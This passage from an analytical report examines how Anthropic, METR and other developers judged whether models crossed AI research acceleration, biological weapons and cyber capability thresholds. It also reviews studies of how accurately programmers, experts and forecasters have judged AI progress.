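Anthropic can fairly say that its public statement matched its best guess, but nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Suppose an evaluator's best estimate is 1.9, with a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. "Not yet a factor of 2" and "plausibly more than a factor of 2" both describe that belief accurately, but readers would react to them very differently. The 40 percent is more useful than the best estimate for deciding on safeguards, because a developer that will act on a 5 percent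 chance of crossing the threshold shouldn't be reassured by a best guess just below it.

The two versions show that Anthropic gave the public the more reassuring of two defensible descriptions, but not why. Motivated reasoning could explain that choice, but so could a wish to avoid exaggerating what Anthropic's products can do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained more broadly that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections in the August report but left its conclusions unchanged.

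### METR's assessment of the acceleration

METR also published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

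Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the effect of the analysts' choices. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

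The choice of models also affected the estimate, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

An analyst could therefore have defended 1.1 or 2.9, depending on whether they wanted a reassuring or an alarming answer. METR guarded against this by publishing the whole range, but most people will remember only the central figure. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sentence omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest and progress is easiest to measure.

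METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current increase, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff differed on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now used AI to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

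Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### How much of the acceleration counts

The answer depends on how an evaluator uses the 80 percent figure. If the earlier pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, it added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the pace with only AI's contribution is 1.72. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply an AI-caused acceleration of about 1.7.

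The same calculation gives these results for other estimates of the overall pace:

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace counting only AI's 80 percent of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all companies) | 1.32 |
| 1.5 (lower end of the interval) | 1.40 |
| 1.9 (METR's main benchmark estimate) | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the interval) | 2.44 |

By this method, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 before AI's contribution alone doubled the rate of progress. That is well above METR's main estimate but within its interval.

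An evaluator could also ask how much faster Anthropic is moving than it would without AI. The other factors account for the remaining 20 percent of the increase, or 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6. An evaluator could therefore report 1.9, 1.7 or 1.6 from the same evidence, depending on the question.

A change in Anthropic's policy affects which number to use. In April, the company stressed that it cared about the acceleration AI had caused, not the overall pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July. Under that version, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than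 to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Under the April approach, 1.7 falls short of a doubling. The July wording counts the whole 1.9 if AI plausibly explains it, and the gap between 1.9 and a doubling is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could still have disputed the baseline. METR compared the new pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the July wording refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR acknowledged that a slow stretch before late 2025 might exaggerate the later increase. If the fastest sustained rate had been 20 percent above METR's baseline, for instance, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6.

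Cotra also argued that doubling overall progress is a bigger achievement than it sounds. In the earlier example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra put the required speed-up in algorithmic progress at roughly two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the overall pace and AI's share of it.

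Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra calculated that if labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so she guessed that the figure might now be about 10 times. She found this surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported.

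The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra called her estimate very uncertain, and substantially different assumptions would be reasonable. In the poll, staff used emoji reactions to answer a question about their own work. If they had reported a 30-fold speed-up, someone who expected rapid acceleration could have attributed the difference to people's tendency to overestimate their productivity. Confirmation bias could therefore favour declaring a threshold crossed, because an evaluator could count a match as support and still explain away a mismatch.

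### The decision in November

Published estimates of the acceleration had been rising for weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Including more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

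Anchoring would produce gradual increases like these if evaluators started from the last estimate and adjusted too little each time. A real acceleration would look the same, and the later estimates used previously unavailable data on newer models.

People with no product to sell had also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. These errors suggest that someone could underestimate the acceleration without a commercial reason, but they don't excuse Anthropic's, because the company had far more information than outsiders did.

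METR's evaluations of individual models did not independently assess whether they crossed the threshold. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days and said it wasn't trying to verify claims about any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR (2026) also published observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on 23 September, before it finished its study of the acceleration. It saw a substantial improvement over the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

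Anthropic declared the threshold met the day after METR published that summary, relying mainly on expected models and its overall pace, as Zinner reported. The July wording allows for both. In April, Anthropic had answered "no" to whether the threshold was met, based on how much acceleration AI had already caused. The answer changed because both the evidence and the question had changed, and the published record doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic could still have answered "no" if it had applied the April approach to METR's main estimate.

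Several of Anthropic's choices over the whole series made the danger look smaller. It rechecked only the worrying answers, counted a blank as a "no", discounted the Mythos Preview survey in advance, and told the public "not yet" when it privately thought a factor of two was plausible. Bias would produce this kind of one-sided pattern, but METR and other critics were looking for weaknesses in reassuring conclusions, so they were more likely to find errors of this kind. Anthropic also made choices that went the other way. It published survey numbers that it suspected were too high, and in November it declared the threshold met without waiting for a model that could replace its researchers.

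Mowshowitz objected that none of this should have surprised anyone. He said people inside the AI companies had been reporting for some time that progress was accelerating, and that anyone who changed their mind greatly because of METR's assessment had been making a mistake before it. Anthropic had privately described it as plausible in August that it had already passed a factor of two, which supports part of his case. If the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's "no" was wrong for almost four months. METR's judgment that those models posed little risk of catastrophe suggests that the delay did limited harm, but the delay also postponed the extra logging, security work and outside review that Anthropic had promised.

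## Published decisions on biological and cyber thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stricter safeguards to models that nobody had shown to be over a biological threshold. These decisions are evidence that evaluators do not always lean toward "not crossed".

### Answering "yes" without proof

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), since October 2024 the company had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so doubt about a model's capabilities counted in favour of safeguards.

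In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but that it couldn't clearly rule this out. The model had done better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic released it with a stricter set of filters and security controls, called AI Safety Level 3, as a "precautionary, provisional action".

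Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under lighter safeguards, so it wasn't applying the same caution to every model. The process did lean toward finding danger, though. One team tested the models and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The people deciding saw the highest score that any snapshot had achieved on each test, which can only raise the estimate.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

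Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow an answer between "yes" and "no" on whether a model has crossed a main capability threshold. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks. It later reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the one for biological and similar weapons. It didn't declare that either model had crossed the main threshold.

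*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues for more intermediate levels. When a threshold describes only the final danger, any missing piece of the capability is a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. With intermediate levels, partial evidence becomes a reason to escalate, and the developer has to justify not escalating. Under the proposal, developers would also commit in advance to the results that trigger each level, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning. Google DeepMind is free to move its alert thresholds, which weakens the protection that advance commitment provides.

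A precautionary decision that a model may have crossed a threshold protects people only if the developer applies the safeguards it requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report.

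A precautionary "yes" also removes much of the reason to check whether it was right. Sixteen months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic's models had improved enormously, but the company still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. It now treats its most capable models as over that threshold by default. Nobody can tell from these decisions how often evaluators raise false alarms.

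### Cyber restrictions with and without a threshold

Anthropic made its most restrictive decision about cyber attacks without using a capability threshold. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyber attacks, hadn't required this restriction. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called this arrangement "more than a little nuts", even if it works in practice.

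Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable product by holding the model back, though none of its own rules required it to. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to place Astra at Critical also put a heavy burden on the company, because it required safeguards even during development. Both decisions are harder to reconcile with a general tendency to judge thresholds "not crossed" than the precautionary decisions in biology, which still allowed developers to release their products.

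The evidence is also easier to check in cyber security. Evaluators can test directly whether a model can break into a current web browser. Nobody can responsibly build a novel pathogen to see whether a model's design works, so evaluators in biology have to rely on plans, partial tasks and expert opinion. If Kunda's account of motivated reasoning is right, evaluators' wishes should therefore influence biological decisions more. A developer may also want to advertise its model's hacking skills, so deciding that the model crossed a cyber threshold doesn't prove that commercial motives were absent, even when that decision burdens the developer.

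In June 2026, Anthropic adopted a less burdensome arrangement, releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, with filters that detected cyber requests and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those filters, and only vetted partners could use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes much the same arrangement in November, with Mythos available to organisations that apply for access.

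### Rewording the threshold for novel weapons

In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that a very literal reading of its novel-weapons threshold would cover Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. It did so on 26 May, two days before it published the system card for Opus 4.8 and two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Anthropic printed the two versions side by side in the Opus 4.8 card. They differ in several ways:

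| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise that is the main barrier |
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the team can do | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Complete the whole path from design to deployment, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
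| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic had a reasonable case for changing the wording, since a threshold that many existing models have already crossed can't identify which ones need more protection. Anthropic also argued that the threshold would be meaningless if it covered the same abilities as the one for known weapons. An earlier version of the policy had already described raising entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team, so Anthropic didn't invent the demanding interpretation to clear Mythos Preview.

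Mowshowitz objected to the change and to how Anthropic described it. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the threshold, but in the Opus 4.8 card it called the change a clarification. Mowshowitz considered the new threshold strictly harder to cross. He argued that a shortage of world-class specialists is only one of many barriers that together protect against such weapons, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He also doubted that a model has to help with every stage to be dangerous.

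The new wording is much more demanding about the kind of help a model must give, which is probably the most important change. But it is less demanding in two other ways. It covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the old wording required far worse, and it assumes a richer team that needs less from the model.

This affects the decision on Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran no expert trials or uplift trials for that model, because Mythos Preview was more capable overall and had been below the threshold. It argued that its past reasons for answering "no" would still hold under the new wording. Anthropic would be right if the new threshold were strictly harder to cross, as Mowshowitz believed, because any model below the old threshold would also be below the new one. The lower requirement for harm makes this less certain.

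*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions the decision to skip the trials, given that Anthropic had just rewritten the threshold and Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests. One of those leads was small, at 0.786 to 0.768 for predicting how RNA sequences behave. Mowshowitz also disliked the omission, but he agreed that Opus 4.8 added little risk and didn't think it had crossed even the old threshold.

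The wording mattered much more for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that, without its safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. These assessments are very close to "significantly help" and go well beyond the general productivity gains that Anthropic had dismissed in April. Anthropic could still have answered "no" under its narrower April interpretation, but that answer would have been much harder to defend under the old wording.

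In his review of the August risk report, Mowshowitz argued that developers should honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing toward a release will find reasons to make exceptions, and commitments are supposed to guard against that. He accepted that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he complained that they change the rules too easily, especially when a decision is pending.

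Anthropic announced that it intended to change the threshold two months before releasing Mythos 5, which is better than changing it after seeing that model's results. But it made the announcement while explaining why another model shouldn't count as crossing the threshold, and it may already have known a good deal about Mythos 5 when it settled the final wording. It could have kept its commitment and still corrected the wording by applying the old threshold to models already in testing and the new one only to later models.

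### What the experts graded

Under the new wording, the question is whether a model can replace a rare specialist, and Anthropic relies heavily on experts to judge this. For the April trials of Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated what results it would consider notable. In one trial, ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and outside experts graded the plans. The graders judged no plan to be both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out. Anthropic would have considered even one such plan notable, provided the results stood out from those of earlier models.

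Even that result wouldn't automatically have put the model over the threshold. Anthropic called its marks "benchmarks of notable capability", so someone still had to decide how many notable results were enough to conclude that the model had crossed it. Without pre-registration, readers also couldn't confirm that Anthropic had chosen a mark before seeing the results, unless the mark had appeared in an earlier system card.

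For the June trials of Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its marks for the automated tests but stated none for the trials with people. One of the trials with people tested the new threshold almost directly. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists had expertise in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the scientific quality and feasibility of the plans.

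Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but it hadn't stated what result would count as crossing. The result was sufficient if generalists only had to match specialists, but no result from this task could have counted if the task also had to involve a weapon and a full test of the design.

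Six teams are too few to settle much. If expertise made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places 20 percent of the time (3/6 × 2/5). The result therefore isn't good evidence that generalists are better, but the threshold only requires them to be as good as specialists, and a large advantage for specialists would have made this result unlikely. A bigger problem is that Anthropic reported no teams working without the model, so it's unclear how much of an advantage specialists normally have on this task.

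Anthropic's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 included a similar exercise. This time, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but graders couldn't reliably tell which group had written which plans. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise agreed that generalists had largely closed the gap, though specialists still noticed details that the model missed. An evaluator could use "largely" to argue either that the model had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

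Experts also disagreed about Mythos 5.1. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated its help a 3, equivalent to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it a 0. The median is 3 and the average is 2, so the choice between them changes the result by a whole grade. Under the April rule, which required at least three 4s for novel weapons, a panel of three chemists could produce a signal only if all three gave a 4. The experts also rated the feasibility of attack plans they had helped to write, which may have made them too generous.

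*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* concludes from the public evidence that the model is probably below the threshold. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on the subjective grades of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and for disclosing no outside check of its biological assessment, although Anthropic had given outsiders access for other kinds of risk. The review also questions an automated test in which people had two or three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model had a budget worth about $50. It estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. More computing time might have raised the model's score.

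### The close decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic decided in June that Mythos 5 was below the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It decided against this threshold being crossed mainly because the model rarely had original ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. The model often continued with plans even after noticing their flaws, and in a separate trial, no team using it produced an attack plan without critical gaps.

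Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. The company had seen this most clearly in software engineering and believed it applied to biology too. That is a sensible prior, but it can only lower the estimate, and Anthropic didn't say by how much.

Anthropic discounted some reassuring evidence too. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology task, below both the 0.80 mark and Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, and didn't conclude that the model was less dangerous. No decision depended on this result, however, because the task concerned known weapons, for which Anthropic was already applying safeguards. Anthropic also thought better prompting and software would probably fix some weaknesses testers had found, such as invented citations.

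Anthropic answered "no" but still added filters to Fable 5 that restricted advanced biology research and passed blocked requests to a weaker model. Its policy for a "yes" calls for protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 across a wider range of uses, as well as identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and advising governments on them. Anthropic had therefore already done much of what a "yes" would have required.

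Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from causing catastrophic harm with a stolen model. It also conceded that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. Although Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the recommended standard alone, declaring the threshold crossed would still have been awkward, because it would have been releasing a model without the security it recommends for everyone. This gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, though there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

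Anthropic reached the same conclusion again in September, when it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold and applied the same extra safeguards. It also found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

### The direction of error and the cost of safeguards

The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent show that developers don't always require proof before answering "yes". Both companies admitted they were uncertain and chose to be cautious, which could be the right choice even if neither model was dangerous. The decisions therefore don't show that evaluators overestimate danger.

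Anthropic has repeatedly answered "yes" for known weapons, where it already had the safeguards, and "no" for novel weapons, where a "yes" would have exposed weaknesses in its security. Incentives could explain this pattern, but so could accurate judgment, since models should be able to help with known weapons before they can help invent new ones. The rewording and the missing marks made it easier to answer "no" on Mythos 5, but the outside review of the slightly more capable Mythos 5.1 also supported a "no".

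Filters place little burden on a developer because it can still release the model. Anthropic wrote that it had designed Fable 5's filters for broad coverage so it could launch sooner, and that it would make them more precise later. In the meantime, legitimate researchers bore much of the burden. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology.

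More precise filters also change when a precautionary "yes" makes sense. In the earlier example, a miss did 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, which put the cutoff at 5 percent. Suppose that all the harm from a false alarm comes from blocked requests, and that the improved filters prevent as much harm as before. An 85 percent cut in blocked requests then reduces F from 1 to 0.15, and the cutoff falls to 0.15 / 19.15, or about 0.8 percent. A developer could then have good reason to use the filters even if it was fairly confident that its model was safe.

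Safeguards that impose little burden also make mistakes in judgment less harmful, because a developer can apply them across a wide range of risk estimates. An evaluator who estimates a risk at 3 percent when it should be 8 would still recommend filters if the cutoff were 0.8 percent, but not if it were 5 percent. Protecting against a state stealing a model, or against the dangers of automated AI research, is more burdensome. This is partly why it was so hard to avoid the dispute over a factor of two by simply answering "yes".

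## Tests of how accurately people judge what AI can do

Researchers can't score most published threshold decisions for accuracy because nobody knows the right answers. They have instead compared related judgments with measured results, such as estimates of how much time AI saves a programmer or forecasts of when a model will match experts on a hard test. People have made large errors, both overestimating and underestimating AI.

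### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each of 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, the programmer first estimated how long the work would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, so nobody could save the easy tasks for AI.

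The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. Before the study, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had reduced their time by 20 percent.

Outside experts predicted the result less accurately. The researchers described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and the machine learning experts 38 percent.

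The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study included so few programmers. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the true effect may have been close to zero. But the whole interval is far from the 20 percent time saving people perceived, so the evidence that they were wrong is stronger than the evidence for a slowdown.

The programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Their error about AI was mostly a shared bias, which averaging their answers wouldn't have removed.

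Screen recordings offer some clues about the cause. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it was also faster.

### Why the slowdown is out of date

Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other settings or later models. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18 percent (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new programmers' time by 4 percent (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both confidence intervals included zero.

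METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended to stay out of the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken.

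METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. If the 18 percent estimate is about right, the returning programmers' earlier belief that AI saved them 20 percent of their time had become roughly true within a year. Anthropic's critics cited the 2025 trial to discount its staff surveys. An evaluator who still discounts staff reports of faster work for that reason could now be underestimating the speedup.

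In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that the median participant thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, which METR suspects is because they had the earlier findings in mind. Knowing about the bias may have made their estimates more accurate, or they may have anchored on an old result.

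Records of output don't rely on self-reports, but they can overstate productivity gains if AI makes code longer than it needs to be. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher could get done, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote 47 percent more code per hour of expected work, even though they took longer to finish. If all of that extra code was padding, and Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the eightfold increase shrinks to 5.4-fold.

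### A virology test that experts expected to last until 2030

People who predict progress in AI have often underestimated it, the opposite of the programmers' mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters predicted when models would reach various abilities. Most participants thought models would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

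Participants were partly wrong about existing models as well as future ones. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a Google model released in February 2024 already beat the median virologist on the test. Beating the median virologist is easier than beating the best team, but the result suggests that models were much closer to matching that team than most participants assumed. Participants had little chance of knowing this. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared models with teams of virologists only after the survey had shown how much the result would matter.

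The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if a model matched the top team. By these estimates, o3's result implied a fivefold increase in risk.

But when the institute surveyed another group after August 2025, the median estimate was still 0.3 percent, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The later group may have thought that new safeguards had offset the danger, or that the test was less informative than it had seemed. The two groups were also mostly different people, so the result doesn't prove that anyone went back on an earlier commitment. It does show why developers might want to record in advance what they'll do if a model gets a certain score.

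### Novices in a real laboratory

The later survey also asked for predictions about the 153-person laboratory trial described earlier, in which novices attempted three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the predictions of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts. This time, most people overestimated what would happen:

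| | Success with the internet only | Success with the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, mostly because they overestimated novices. They expected 30 percent of novices to succeed without AI, and expected AI to raise that rate by only a third. People who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it is to learn. The superforecasters were much closer on the success rates, though they expected AI to double them. The groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

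The trial gives only an imprecise estimate of how much AI helped. The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. By a standard approximation, those counts are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth of the rate without it to AI almost tripling that rate. The forecasters' medians implied that AI would a little more than double the rate. The trial doesn't rule that out, but it does rule out their expectation that about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would succeed.

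In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers shouldn't treat a result like this as evidence of safety merely because it isn't statistically significant. They want researchers to name the smallest effect that would be worrying (their example is a fivefold improvement) and then test whether the data exclude it. The approximation above excludes a fivefold improvement, but an evaluator who would worry about a doubling would need a bigger trial.

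Experience with easier tests may explain some of the overestimate. Scale AI reported that novices with language models outperformed a group with only internet access on nearly all of a set of entirely computer-based biology tasks. Someone who had seen such results could easily have expected more success in the laboratory. After learning the outcome of the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

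### Forecasts of benchmarks and mathematics

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about a wide range of future events, and it has since scored the first 38 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the forecasters underestimated AI on three language and mathematics benchmarks. They were even more surprised when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across all four questions, experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

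The four surprises were in the same direction, but they aren't independent evidence of poor judgment. They all depended on how fast AI improved, so anyone who misjudged the overall pace would probably have been wrong about all four. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which forecasters recruited by Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 also underestimated benchmark progress. This gives more reason to think the error is common. One group of superforecasters missed by the widest margin, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

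The median forecast in the 2022 study was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. However, it was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and it still underestimated AI because most of the forecasters did.

Forecasters did much better over a single year. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 people, mainly through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter, to predict the best scores at the end of 2025:

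| Test | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cyber security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

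Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they weren't a typical group of experts. They still underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Some had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous, so suspicion about a developer's incentives can lead to a wrong answer.

The same survey may show anchoring. Participants predicted the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies after being given a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that tripling a more current figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. The old figure may have lowered the forecasts a little, but most of the error came from underestimating growth.

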